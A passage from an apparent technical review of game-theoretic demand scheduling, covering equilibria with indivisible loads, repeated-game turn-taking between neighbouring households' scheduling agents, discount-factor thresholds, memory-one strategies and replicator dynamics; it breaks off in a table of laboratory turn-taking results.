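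Other researchers use potential games to reach the hopeful conclusion. In a potential game, a single function of all the players' choices falls whenever one player changes its choice to lower its own cost, so players who keep improving one at a time must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Barbato, Capone and colleagues apply this idea in *A Distributed Demand-Side Management Framework for the Smart Grid* to appliances whose runs can't be split, so that only the start time can be chosen. They claim that the equilibrium minimises the total price paid.

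Their proof assumes that one appliance's load is negligible next to total demand. This is reasonable for a city district, but in the two-household example one appliance is half of the demand. A potential function alone also isn't enough to support the conclusion. The schedule that minimizes the function is an equilibrium, but there may be others in which no player can improve alone but two could by changing together. Barbato, Capone and colleagues, in *A Power Scheduling Game for Reducing the Peak Demand of Residential Users*, simulated groups of one to five houses and cut the peak by up to 20% when five of each house's eleven appliances could shift. They compared the result with houses that did no scheduling, which shows that scheduling helped, but testing the claim about efficiency would require a comparison with the cheapest schedule.

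### What happens when appliances can't be split

Najy, Crandall and Zeineldin (2013) challenged the 2010 result in *A Critical Assessment of Cost-Based Nash Methods for Demand Scheduling*. A household appliance usually draws a fixed amount of power, so a scheduler can choose only when to start it. The proof of a unique equilibrium fails when loads are not freely divisible, and Najy and colleagues gave a counterexample.

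Suppose two households share a day with three time slots, and the cost of each slot in cents is the square of their combined demand in kilowatt-hours. The first household has to use 1 kilowatt-hour in slot 1 and can run another 2 in any one slot. The second has to use 5 in slot 2 and can run another 2.5 in any one slot. The cheapest plan puts the 2 in slot 1 and the 2.5 in slot 3, for a total of 40.25 cents. Swapping those two loads raises the total to 41.25 cents, and both households pay slightly more. But neither can lower its bill by moving its load alone, so two schedulers that start from the swapped plan will never leave it.

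With six users, one movable load each and six time slots, there are 46,656 possible schedules, and Najy and colleagues found that 50 of them are equilibria. When they ran the scheduling procedure 100,000 times from random starting points, it reached the best equilibrium in 5.7% of runs.

The differences in cost were small. The best equilibrium cost 157.58 cents, the most common result cost 158.92, and the most expensive equilibrium reached in any run cost 162.47, about 3% more than the best. In a larger simulation, with ten customers and twenty flexible loads each, the ratio of peak to average demand was almost always within 2% of the ideal. Najy and colleagues concluded that the procedure is more likely to come close to the optimum in larger systems. When agents consider only their bills, indivisible appliances seem to lead to many slightly wasteful schedules but few very wasteful ones.

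Their other objection concerns preferences and leads to the household game. Two users each choose between two slots. Each values running in slot 1 at 3 points and slot 2 at 1 point. Electricity costs each user 2 points if they choose the same slot and 1 point if they don't. If both choose slot 1, each nets 1 point. If they choose different slots, the user in slot 1 nets 2 points and the other nets 0. If both choose slot 2, each loses 1 point. Slot 1 is therefore better for each user whatever the other does, so both choose it, and demand is as concentrated as possible even though the scheme was meant to spread it out.

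On the scale of the cost table, p is exactly 1 in this example. Moving alone is 1 point worse than sharing, and congestion also takes away 1 point. The users total 2 points whether they share slot 1 or use separate slots, so sharing raises the peak without lowering their total. If slot 1 were worth 2.5 points instead of 3, p would be 0.5. The users would then total 1 point by sharing and 1.5 by separating, making the example a true dilemma.

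Whether the case p = 1 is a problem depends on whose costs count, so Jacquot and colleagues use two measures. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost, discomfort included. The price of efficiency is the same ratio for the electricity alone. In the example of Najy and colleagues, the electricity costs 4 points when the users share a slot and 2 when they separate, so the price of efficiency is 2. A network company would consider that peak a failure, but the users would not, because their joint payoff is as high as it can be.

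Preferences also give households a reason to lie, which they don't have in the 2010 model. Najy and colleagues warn that a user could report a movable load as fixed, pushing neighbours who care only about cost out of the popular slot. This works best against a neighbour whose p is below 0, because that neighbour will move as soon as it expects the user to stay.

### How much worse trained agents did

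The examples so far use either arithmetic or schedulers that know the exact prices. For the full scheduling problem, Perera and colleagues trained their agents with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. They drew the owners' discomfort rates at random between 0 and 10 per hour of delay, so these rates may not resemble what real owners would report.

With six households, the agents' highest cost over the 130 test days was more than double the highest optimal cost. These two maximums may fall on different days, so we can infer little from them about a typical day.

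The two-household table can't produce a gap that large. If both households use the peak, their total is the cost of their energy plus two congestion costs. If one moves, the total is the same energy cost plus that household's discomfort, which is at least one congestion cost whenever p is above 0. The ratio between the two totals is therefore below 2, and in the worked example, where congestion doubles the price, it can't exceed 1.33. With six households the ratio can be higher, because moving one or two may spare all the others the higher price.

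The gap could therefore come from a dilemma among the six households, from poor training, or from agents settling on one of several expensive equilibria. Calculating the cheapest equilibrium for each test day would help to tell these apart. The difference between the optimal cost and that equilibrium's cost comes from the households' incentives, and anything the agents pay above it comes from how they learned.

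## What does repetition make possible, and how patient must the agents be?

Two neighbours on the same line face the same cost table every day. Their agents are therefore in a repeated game, which the same players play over and over, so each can base today's choice on what happened on earlier days. One agent can move its household's appliance today because the neighbour moved yesterday, or refuse to because the neighbour didn't. With two households, the agents don't need to exchange messages, since each can subtract its own household's use from total demand to see when the other appliance ran.

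An agent in a repeated game takes into account its costs on all days. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to tomorrow's cost relative to today's. A cost of 1 tomorrow counts as δ, the same cost a day later counts as δ², and a cost of 1 every day for ever adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Multiplying any such total by 1 − δ gives an average daily cost in the same units as the cost table.

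### What the discount factor measures

People often describe δ as patience, but most of it is the chance that the game goes on. Bahrami and Wong, in *An Autonomous Demand Response Program in Smart Grid with Foresighted Users*, simulate 2,100 households that shift their loads in rotation, and they write

δ = q / (1 + s),

where q is the probability that there will be another day and s is the daily interest rate. They take q = 0.95 and a Canadian interest rate of 1% a year, which they put at 0.0029% a day, and arrive at δ = 0.949. Interest hardly matters here, because with no interest at all δ would be 0.95.

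A game that continues each day with probability q lasts 1/(1 − q) days on average, so q = 0.95 means about 20 days. That seems short even for Bahrami and Wong's setting, since they note that utilities plan such programmes for several months to several years. An average of six months would put q at about 0.995. Two households that expect to share a line for five years would have a δ of about 0.9994 at the same interest rate. A δ close to 1 therefore looks normal for neighbours who play every day, although Perera and colleagues consider it far from most real situations.

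Several things can make δ lower than this. δ applies to each round of the game, and a round is not always a day. If the appliance is a washing machine that runs once a week, a daily δ of 0.95 becomes 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, between washes. The same happens when the price step produces a dilemma only on some days. The game can also end long before anybody moves house, because a tariff ends or a household switches suppliers. A designer chooses an agent's δ in training, so it may differ from the owner's real prospects.

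### A known last day

Suppose both agents know that one household is moving out after 30 June. On 30 June their choices cannot affect any later day, so each agent faces the one-shot game and runs its appliance at the preferred time, whatever has happened before. On 29 June both agents can foresee this, so their choices affect only that day's cost, and both choose Preferred again. The same argument applies to the 28th and so on, back to the first day. This is backward induction, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* works through for the prisoner's dilemma.

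A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one whose threats and promises would be worth carrying out after every possible history. *Problem Set 6* (Ball, 2025), written for MIT students, recalls the general result that if a one-day game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, repeating it any fixed number of times gives exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the household game with p between 0 and 1, the one-day equilibrium is for both to stay, so repeating the game for a fixed number of days leads to a shared peak every day.

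The two 7.5-kilowatt chargers, with p = −0.2, avoid this because their one-day game has more than one equilibrium. They can alternate through the last day, since each day's arrangement is an equilibrium of the one-day game.

Backward induction also applies to how Perera and colleagues train their agents, because each training episode for two households lasts two days. An agent that counts only its owner's costs within an episode has no reason to move its load on day two, and therefore none on day one.

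The argument depends on complete certainty. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, with a slight doubt about the players' payoffs, a long but finite game can come close to almost any outcome the players would accept. In the household game, each agent would need only a small suspicion that its neighbour might be the sort that returns favours.

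### When taking turns pays

If nobody knows the last day, the agents can try turn-taking, in which one household moves today, the other moves tomorrow, and so on. To keep the arrangement going, each agent takes its turn as long as both households have kept to the pattern, and if either breaks it, the agent chooses Preferred for ever.

The household due to move pays 1 + p today, nothing tomorrow, 1 + p the day after, and so on. These costs add up to (1 + p)/(1 − δ²). If it stays instead, it pays 1 today, and 1 on every later day because the neighbour stops moving too. That adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Taking its turn is at least as good when

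(1 + p)/(1 − δ²) ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this reduces to 1 + p ≤ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ p. The household whose turn it is to stay has no reason to break the pattern, because moving would add a cost of 2 + p.

In the worked example, the household due to move gives up $50 today and saves $250 tomorrow, when it runs its appliance alone at the preferred time. The bargain is worth keeping if the chance of another day is at least one in five. For an owner with p = 0.8, the chance would have to be at least four in five. When neighbours with different values of p alternate, δ must be at least as high as the larger p.

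Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, found the same threshold for a family of two-player games. It is the loss from taking the bad turn instead of clashing, divided by the gain from taking the good turn instead of clashing. In the household game, the loss is p and the gain is 1, so the threshold is p. They also found that alternation is an equilibrium at any discount factor when a player would accept the bad turn even if the game were played only once, as with the two chargers.

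In the one-shot game, an agent moves its load only if the hourly discomfort η is below wΔ. Substituting p = η/(wΔ) − 1 into δ ≥ p shows that an agent that takes turns will move if

η ≤ (1 + δ)wΔ.

With 5-kilowatt appliances and a price step of $5, a household that plays the game only once will shift its load if its discomfort rate is at most $25 an hour. Repetition at δ = 0.95 raises that limit to $48.75, close to the $50 limit that someone paying both bills would choose. Repetition can therefore resolve nearly all of the dilemma at a discount factor that is, if anything, low for neighbours.

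Turn-taking doesn't split the gain quite evenly, because the household that moves first pays sooner. Its average cost is (1 + p)/(1 + δ), and the other's average cost is δ times that. At δ = 0.95, the two households in the example pay about $404 and $396 a day on average, compared with $500 each at the shared peak. At the threshold, δ = 0.2, the first mover pays $500, the same as at the shared peak, and its neighbour pays $300.

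Alternation isn't always necessary, because the cost table leaves out some start times. If two households both prefer seven in the morning, one can start at two in the morning and the other at noon every day, at a cost of $400 each. A household that goes back to seven saves $25 that day but pays $500 instead of $400 every day after. The saving isn't worth it when 25(1 − δ) ≤ 100δ, which again gives δ ≥ 0.2. With this arrangement the agents don't have to keep track of turns, but the day must have enough room on both sides of the preferred time.

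### Why nothing works below the threshold

When δ is below p, replacing the daily swap with longer cycles, random draws or elaborate punishments does not help. Perera and colleagues derive the condition only for alternation, and the proof below is a separate calculation that uses their cost table.

In any equilibrium, each household's average future cost is at most 1, because it can always choose Preferred for ever, which never costs it more than 1 a day. The lowest possible joint cost on any day is 1 + p, when exactly one household moves, so the two average future costs add up to at least 1 + p. Since neither is above 1, neither can be below p.

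Now consider an agent that moves its household's appliance today. This costs at least p more than staying: exactly p if the neighbour stays, and 2 + p if the neighbour also moves. The most that the household can get in return is a fall in its average future cost from 1 to p. All the future days together have a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is δ/(1 − δ). Moving can therefore pay only if

p ≤ (1 − p) × δ/(1 − δ),

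which simplifies to δ ≥ p. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, for example, moving costs 0.5 today and can bring back at most 0.33.

The proof holds however much the agents remember and whether or not they randomise, so a more sophisticated agent could not do better. The proof also shows that daily alternation requires the least patience of any possible arrangement. It does not cover payments between the households, because they change the cost table.

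### What becomes possible at the threshold

If both agents can see the same random signal, the set of equilibria grows abruptly when δ reaches p. Each possible result can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two households' average costs. When δ < p, the only equilibrium point is (1, 1), the shared peak. When δ ≥ p, every point in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (p, 1) and (1, p) is an equilibrium. This result is also calculated from the cost table and is not in the paper.

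No equilibrium can lie outside the triangle, because neither household accepts a cost above 1 and the joint cost cannot be below 1 + p. The remaining step is to show that the agents can reach the corners. They reach (1, 1) by always choosing Preferred. At (1, p), the neighbour of the household that moves today gets the whole gain from cooperation.

At the corner (1, p), the household that moves pays 1 + p today. For its average to be 1, its average cost from tomorrow must be 1 + p − p/δ, and its neighbour's must be p/δ. If δ is at least p, then p/δ is at most 1, so these two costs lie on the edge between (1, p) and (p, 1), and the agents can reach them by using the shared signal to draw a lottery between the two corners. If the household refuses to move, both choose Preferred for ever and it pays an average of 1, so refusing gains it nothing. The corner (p, 1) works the same way with the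 roles reversed, and a lottery over all three corners produces any other point in the triangle.

At δ = p, the lottery always swaps the roles, so the households alternate. At higher values of δ, the lottery can keep the same household moving for long stretches. In the worked example with very patient agents, the corner ($500, $300) corresponds to one household moving on five days out of six and its neighbour on the sixth. This would be an equilibrium, even though the household that moves more often would pay as much as if neither had ever cooperated.

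The result is a sharp version of the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome in which each does better than the worst the others can impose. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for subgame-perfect equilibria with discounting. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) presents an earlier version by Friedman, in which the players threaten to return to the one-day equilibrium. Friedman's threat is enough for the household game, because the one-day equilibrium costs each household 1, the most a hostile neighbour can impose.

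Neither theorem gives the value of δ at which this starts. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that repeated dealings explain cooperation much more convincingly if the required discount factor is 0.7 than if it is 0.9999. Stahl (1991), in *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs*, treated the equilibrium payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as a function of the discount factor.

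Perera and colleagues draw the cooperative region for different values of p and find that it shrinks as moving becomes more inconvenient. The triangle's two short sides have length 1 − p, so a household can save at most 0.8 of the congestion cost at p = 0.2 and at most half of it at p = 0.5. The corner (1, 1) belongs to the triangle at every δ, so sharing the peak every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

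### Comparing ways to share the burden

Neighbours can share the burden in several ways, some of which require more patience than others. In each case below, if either agent breaks the pattern, both play Preferred for ever after.

With a daily coin toss, both agents see a signal each morning that decides who moves. The loser pays 1 + p today and, on average, (1 + p)/2 on every later day. It obeys if (1 − δ)(1 + p) + δ(1 + p)/2 ≤ 1, which gives δ ≥ 2p/(1 + p). This requires more patience than alternation because the loser might lose again tomorrow, whereas a household that moves under alternation is sure of its reward the next day.

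The households could also change roles every k days. Cooperation is hardest to sustain at the start of a block, when a household must move for the next k days. Its average cost is then (1 + p)/(1 + δᵏ), which is at most 1 when δᵏ ≥ p. Weekly turns might suit people who like a routine, but a household that moves on Monday would wait a week for its reward.

| Arrangement | Condition | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
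|---|---|---|---|
| Swap every day | δ ≥ p | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss every day | δ ≥ 2p/(1 + p) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Swap every two days | δ² ≥ p | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Swap every week | δ⁷ ≥ p | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Any efficient split, no shared signal | δ ≥ (1 + p)/2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At δ = 0.95, turns can last up to 31 days if p is 0.2, 13 days if p is 0.5, and four days if p is 0.8.

The last row of the table covers splits of the cost that waste nothing, where exactly one household moves every day. With a shared signal, δ ≥ p is enough for all of them. But the agents may not have one. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that assuming a shared signal is a substantial step, and that companies that communicated to create one might break competition law. Two scheduling agents could perhaps use the last digit of a published price, though someone would have to program both to do so.

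Without a signal, the agents can only choose whose turn it is to move each day, so the order of turns has to produce the right average costs. Suppose one household's average cost should be x, somewhere between p and 1. If the neighbour moves today, the household's cost today is zero, so its average from tomorrow must be x/δ. The household will accept an average of at most 1, so this works only if x ≤ δ. If the household moves today instead, its average from tomorrow must be (x − (1 − δ)(1 + p))/δ. This has to be at least p, or the neighbour's average would exceed 1, so x must be at least 1 + p − δ. Every x between p and 1 meets at least one of these conditions only if 1 + p − δ ≤ δ, which gives δ ≥ (1 + p)/2.

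Dasgupta and Ghosh call a set of outcomes self-accessible if the players can reach any outcome in it by playing specific actions today and continuing with an outcome from the same set. Their method checks both that the players can produce a given average and that their agents have reason to keep cooperating along the way. Sorin's lemma, an older result, covers only the first. It shows that patient players can produce any feasible average by ordering the outcomes suitably, which in the household game requires only δ ≥ ½. But some of those orderings would leave a household expecting to pay more than 1 from some day onwards, and its agent would then stop cooperating.

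If δ is between p and (1 + p)/2, the splits that the agents can't reach are the ones in the middle. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, no efficient order of turns gives both households an average between 0.6 and 0.9, so an equal split of 0.75 is impossible. Alternation gives 0.94 and 0.56. So when the agents are only moderately patient, the household that has to start bears clearly more of the cost.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also mention a finding by Yamamoto (2010) that, without a signal, more patience can make some outcomes unreachable. In the household game with p = 0.5, for example, alternation at δ = 0.6 gives a split of 0.94 and 0.56, but at δ = 0.65 no efficient order of turns gives exactly that split, because by the fourth day the household's remaining average would have to fall in the unreachable middle. The practical effect is slight, since alternation still works at δ = 0.65 and gives 0.91 and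 0.59.

The two agents may have different discount factors, for example because different companies trained them. Daily alternation then works if each agent's δ is at least p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agents' discount factors are 0.95 and 0.6. If the more patient one moves first, their average costs are 0.77 and 0.56, for a total of 1.33, less than the 1.5 that the cheapest single day costs. The patient agent in effect lends the impatient one a good day at the start, and the impatient agent values that day more than the patient one minds giving it up. This lowers their combined average cost without saving any extra electricity. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe this kind of trade over time as a general feature of games in which the players discount differently.

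### Agents that remember one day

An endless game has infinitely many possible strategies, so Perera and colleagues limit the agents to a memory of one day, and each agent reacts only to what its neighbour did the day before. Three letters describe an agent's strategy: its choice on the first day, its choice after the neighbour chose Preferred, and its choice after the neighbour chose Away. Each letter has two options, so there are eight strategies. The last column below gives a patient neighbour's best reply, for any δ above p.

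| Strategy | What the agent does | Neighbour's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| PPP | Always Preferred | Always Preferred |
| PPA | Starts with Preferred, then copies the neighbour | Alternate, starting with Away |
| PAP | Starts with Preferred, then does the opposite of the neighbour | Always Preferred |
| PAA | Preferred on the first day, Away ever after | Always Preferred |
| APP | Away on the first day, Preferred ever after | Always Preferred |
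| APA | Starts with Away, then copies the neighbour | Alternate, starting with Preferred |
| AAP | Starts with Away, then does the opposite of the neighbour | Always Preferred |
| AAA | Always Away | Always Preferred |

Only the two mirror strategies, PPA and APA, give the neighbour a reason to move. An agent that does the opposite of its neighbour is especially easy to exploit, because it moves whenever the neighbour stays.

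Perera and colleagues list five pure equilibria, in which neither agent randomises. In three of them, both households stay at Preferred for ever: PPP against PPP, PPA against PPA, and PPP against PPA. In the other two, one household plays PPA and the other APA, or the reverse, and they alternate. By the paper's own cost formulas, all five can exist in the same game only if δ equals p, though the paper treats them as coexisting. The average costs for p = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 illustrate this. Each entry is the cost to the household in the row.

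| | Neighbour plays PPP | Neighbour plays PPA | Neighbour plays APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPP** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **PPA** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| **APA** | 1.01 | 0.62 | 2.20 |

Two PPA agents share the peak forever because each copies the other's first choice. This pair is not an equilibrium, because either agent could cut its average cost from 1 to 0.62 by switching to APA. PPP against PPA is not an equilibrium either, because the household playing PPP would also gain by switching to APA. For δ above p, the equilibria are therefore PPP against PPP and the two alternating pairs. For δ below p, starting with Away no longer lowers an agent's cost, so the alternating pairs stop being equilibria and the three pairs that always stay at the peak all are.

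The correction affects how to interpret the model. An agent that copies its neighbour costs its owner nothing extra against PPP, and a patient neighbour has a good reason to cooperate with it first. Two PPA agents stuck at the shared peak are making a mistake that either could correct alone.

### What happens after a mistake

The pair PPA and APA is a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least p, but it isn't subgame-perfect. Suppose that one day, when only one household is due to move, the other moves too, perhaps because somebody presses the wrong button. Both appliances now run at noon. The next day each agent copies what the other did, so both choose Away again, and this repeats forever. In the worked example each household then pays $800 a day, compared with $500 if they had never tried to cooperate.

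In that position, either agent would do better to deviate from its strategy by choosing Preferred once. The pair would then go back to alternating, and that agent's average cost would drop from 2.2 to 0.58 at δ = 0.95. If the opposite mistake occurs and the household due to move stays, both agents copy Preferred from then on, although a patient household would do better to move once and restart the rotation.

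In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that two tit-for-tat players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if the payoffs and the discount factors match exactly, so any slight change in a discount factor destroys the equilibrium. They call a strategy reactive if it depends only on the other player's past actions, and prove that if one player's strategy is reactive and the equilibrium survives small changes in the other's discount factor, then both players must always defect.

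The proof starts from the fact that a reactive agent ignores its own past. It behaves identically after any two histories that differ only in its own actions, so the other player has the same best replies and the same future cost after both. If that is true over a range of discount factors, the two futures must match day by day. The reactive agent's own choices then have no effect on its future, so it might as well do what is best for today. The proof carries over to the household game, where Preferred is dominant and all four outcomes cost a player different amounts. For PPA and APA, no value of δ would help, because running both appliances at noon for ever is never worth continuing.

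The agents can recover from mistakes by taking turns until somebody breaks the pattern and then choosing Preferred for ever. If both households move by mistake, both agents go back to Preferred. This creates a shared peak, but neither agent can do better by changing its own choice, because both choosing Preferred is an equilibrium of each day's game. If nobody has broken the pattern, continuing the rotation is worthwhile when δ ≥ p. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium under that condition. Each agent needs to remember only whose turn it is and whether anybody has ever broken the pattern.

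The rule is harsh, though, because one wrong button press ends cooperation for good. Lau and Mui mention a milder punishment: restarting the rotation with the defaulter taking the bad turn. In the household game, if the household due to move stays instead, it is still due the next day, and the roles change only once it has moved. The household that isn't due always stays, and if it moves by mistake, the rotation continues as before.

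Skipping a turn under this rule means paying 1 today and facing the same obligation tomorrow, so the rule again deters skipping when δ ≥ p. In the worked example at δ = 0.95, a skipped turn costs the defaulter about $96 in discounted terms, compared with about $1,923 under the rule of Preferred for ever. The milder rule therefore deters a household at every δ where the harsh one does. It also wastes only one day, so the households never both prefer to drop the punishment and start again.

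Bahrami and Wong reach a similar view about forgiveness in their simulation. With two groups of households taking turns, about a week of punishment erased the early advantage of a user who broke the agreement, so the others could resume cooperating on the eighth day. They also let households tolerate small departures from the plan, since people sometimes need power at unexpected times.

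## Which equilibrium will the agents reach, and who moves first?

A rotation sustains itself once one household has moved and the other has stayed, but the agents first have to reach such a day. Patience alone doesn't ensure that they will, because sharing the peak every day is an equilibrium at every δ. Even agents that are both set to take turns have to settle who moves first, and each household would rather go second, which saves it about $8 a day on average in the worked example at δ = 0.95. Lau and Mui (2003) point out in *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* that the folk theorem guarantees that either order can be an equilibrium but doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

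### Two copies of the same program

If one company sells the same scheduling software to both households, two copies of PPA never move, and two copies of APA both schedule their load at noon every day. The households alternate only if one runs PPA and the other runs APA, and neither program has information about which one the other household is running.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, study players in this position. In an allocation game, each player claims one of several prizes, and nobody gets anything if two players claim the same one. Play is symmetric when all the players use the same rule to choose an action based on the game's history. On the first day there is no history, so two copies of a rule without randomness choose the same action. Their histories then match on the second day, so they choose the same action again, and so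 on every day after. The copies can separate only if the rule makes them choose at random and their draws differ. After that, the same rule, such as "stay today if you moved yesterday", can give them different instructions.

Two agents that can identify each other could coordinate from the start if both programs contained a rule such as "the lower house number moves on odd dates." Perera and colleagues' agents can't use such a rule because they observe only prices and total demand.

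### Randomise until the choices differ

In 1957 Luce and Raiffa guessed that players who couldn't talk would settle on alternation "after some preliminary jockeying". Lau and Mui (2005) developed this idea into a strategy in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*. On the first day each agent independently chooses Preferred with probability r. If the two choices match, both randomise again the next day with the same r. Once the choices differ, each agent copies what the other did the day before, so they alternate. In the version that Lau and Mui later applied to games with a dominant action, both agents return to randomising if either breaks the rotation.

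The value of r must leave each agent indifferent between its two actions, since otherwise it would not randomise. For p = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the household that moves first in a rotation has a total discounted cost of 12.3, and its neighbour 11.7. If the choices match, both households pay today's cost and face the same expected total cost tomorrow as they did today. Solving for this expected total gives 12.8, with r = 0.76. The table shows one household's total cost, including future days, for each outcome of the first day.

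| | Neighbour chooses Preferred | Neighbour chooses Away |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred** | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| **Away** | 12.3 | 14.4 |

On a single day, staying is always cheaper. When future days are counted, an agent does better by moving if its neighbour stays and by staying if its neighbour moves. When the neighbour stays with probability 0.76, both actions cost 12.8 on average. If the neighbour moved half the time, staying would cost less on average, so it is not an equilibrium for both agents to move with probability 0.5, even though that would separate them fastest.

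On any day before they separate, the agents both stay with probability 57%, both move with probability 6% and choose differently with probability 37%. On average they reach a rotation on day 2.7, and about one pair in a hundred is still randomising after ten days. Their expected cost is 12.8, compared with an average of 12.0 if somebody had settled the order for them and 20 if they had never cooperated, so they keep about 90% of the possible saving.

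Lau and Mui prove that this equilibrium exists only when δ is above p, the same threshold as for alternation itself, and that the two agents must then use the same r. As δ falls towards p, r rises towards 1 and the wait grows without limit. Their formulas give these values for the household game:

| p | δ | Chance of choosing Preferred | Average day of first separation | Share of the possible saving kept |
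|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 8.5 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.996 | 132 | 2% |

In the last row, the agents are patient enough to keep a rotation going but would need months to start one, and a game with δ = 0.51 lasts only about two days on average. The condition δ ≥ p is therefore too weak for agents that still have to settle the order.

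Longer turns also make the start harder. In the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Lau and Mui found that swapping every round gives the players higher payoffs than taking longer turns. The same reasoning applies to the households. If the agents swapped weekly, the household that moved first would have to run its appliance at noon for a whole week, so both would hold out for the better role. At p = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, each would choose Preferred with probability 0.94, separation would take 8.6 days on average, and the expected cost would rise from 12.8 to 14.2.

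Kuzmics and colleagues prove a stronger version for allocation games. When the roles after separation are unequal, players hold out for the better one, and the delay wastes part of the prize however patient they are. In their example with prizes of 1 and 0, under symmetric play no player can expect more than three quarters of the total. Equal roles are therefore efficient as well as fair. Very patient players could make the roles almost equal by always giving the good turn to whoever has done worse so far. This produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A B B A B A A B, where A and B mark who moves. In the worked example, it would shrink the $8 gap between the households to less than a cent a day. However, a program with a fixed number of memory states cannot generate it. Plain rotation is the simplest rule that becomes efficient as players grow more patient.

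Randomising first also lets agents recover from the accidents that trap PPA and APA, because two agents that collide at noon start drawing at random again instead of copying each other for ever. It doesn't help against a neighbour that always chooses Preferred. On the day after each move, the randomising agent copies its neighbour and stays, then starts drawing again, so it would move on about one day in five with no return, losing about $10 a day on average, until it gave up.

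### Which strategies spread

Would learning agents ever pick up a strategy that moves first, when always choosing Preferred is safe? Perera and colleagues examine this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which successful strategies spread. They imagine two very large populations of agents. Each agent plays against everybody in the other population and nobody in its own. If xᵢ is the share of a population that uses strategy i, that share changes at the rate

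ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Πᵢ − Π̄),

where Πᵢ is the strategy's average payoff against the other population, meaning its cost with a minus sign, and Π̄ is the average payoff in its own population. A strategy that costs less than average gains ground. The model needs two populations because PPA and APA work only as a pair, and in a single population a common strategy would mostly meet itself.

Perera and colleagues included three strategies, PPP, PPA and APA, set p to 0.5 and started the populations from 1,000 random mixes. At δ = 0.51, most runs ended in mixtures of PPP and PPA, where every household shares the peak every day. At δ = 0.95, more runs ended in turn-taking, with one population playing PPA and the other APA.

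The costs of APA, the only one of the three strategies that ever moves first, explain the difference. These are average daily costs, from the paper's own formulas:

| | δ = 0.51 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| APA against PPP | 1.245 | 1.025 |
| APA against PPA | 0.993 | 0.769 |
| APA against APA | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| Sharing the peak every day | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At δ = 0.51, an APA agent loses 0.245 if its neighbour never responds and gains 0.007 if the neighbour does, so a few APA agents can spread only if more than 97% of the other population plays PPA. At δ = 0.95, the loss is 0.025 and the gain is 0.231, so 10% is enough. Almost any uncooperative mixture is therefore stable when agents are impatient (δ = 0.51), but when they are patient (δ = 0.95), an uncooperative mixture survives only if at least nine in ten agents in both populations play PPP.

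Turn-taking is also stable once the populations reach it. Perera and colleagues calculate how quickly a small disturbance dies out, and find that it does so whenever δ is above p. But the slowest part of the recovery is about 65 times slower at δ = 0.51 than at δ = 0.95, so turn-taking is only weakly stable at δ = 0.51.

The two populations can split into a PPA side and an APA side only because their random starting mixes are never quite equal. This difference breaks the tie between them, as the coin does in Lau and Mui. If the mixes were identical, the equations would change both in the same way. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the best they could then reach is a mixture with about 12% APA in each, at an average cost of 0.97 instead of the 0.75 that turn-taking achieves. Two households that buy the same software may not start with different mixes.

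This analysis may apply only partly to real learning agents. The equations assume that every strategy meets the whole mix of opponents and grows according to its exact average cost, whereas a household's agent has one neighbour and a noisy record. The three strategies are also present from the start, while a trained agent would have to discover that copying its neighbour lowers its cost. The agents that Perera and colleagues trained couldn't have discovered this, because their only input is the day's price table and they can't react to what the neighbour did yesterday. There is also no reason for commercial software to start from a random mix. If the supplier ships PPP everywhere, the populations start in the one corner they can't leave, however patient the agents are.

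The comparison between the two values of δ seems more robust than any count of runs because it depends on how much a first mover risks relative to what it can win. Any method that learns from costs would face the same risks and possible gains.

### What people do

People in laboratory experiments solve the first-mover problem fairly often. Lau and Mui report that in an experiment by Prisbrey (1992), where both players had a dominant action as in the household game, 21 of 24 pairs established turn-taking within five rounds. They also describe experiments by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) on repeated choices between traffic routes and by Bornstein and colleagues (1997) on contributions to a public good. In all three experiments, many pairs failed to coordinate at first and then took turns, usually by swapping every round.

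*Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) reports the closest match to the household game. Each pair of students played one of three games for 30 rounds, with sixteen pairs per game, and everybody knew the length. In two of the games, each player had a dominant action. If both chose it, each earned 11. If only one did, that player earned 20 and the other 10 in the low-conflict game, or 29 and 1 in the high-conflict game. If neither did, both earned nothing. On the scale of the household table, p is 1/9 in the low-conflict game and 5/9 in the high-conflict game. The third game paid nothing when the players clashed, so a player gained by giving way and p is negative. Sibly and colleagues counted four switches in a row as turn-taking.

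| Game | p | Pairs taking turns, no messages | Pairs taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dominant action | −0.5 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
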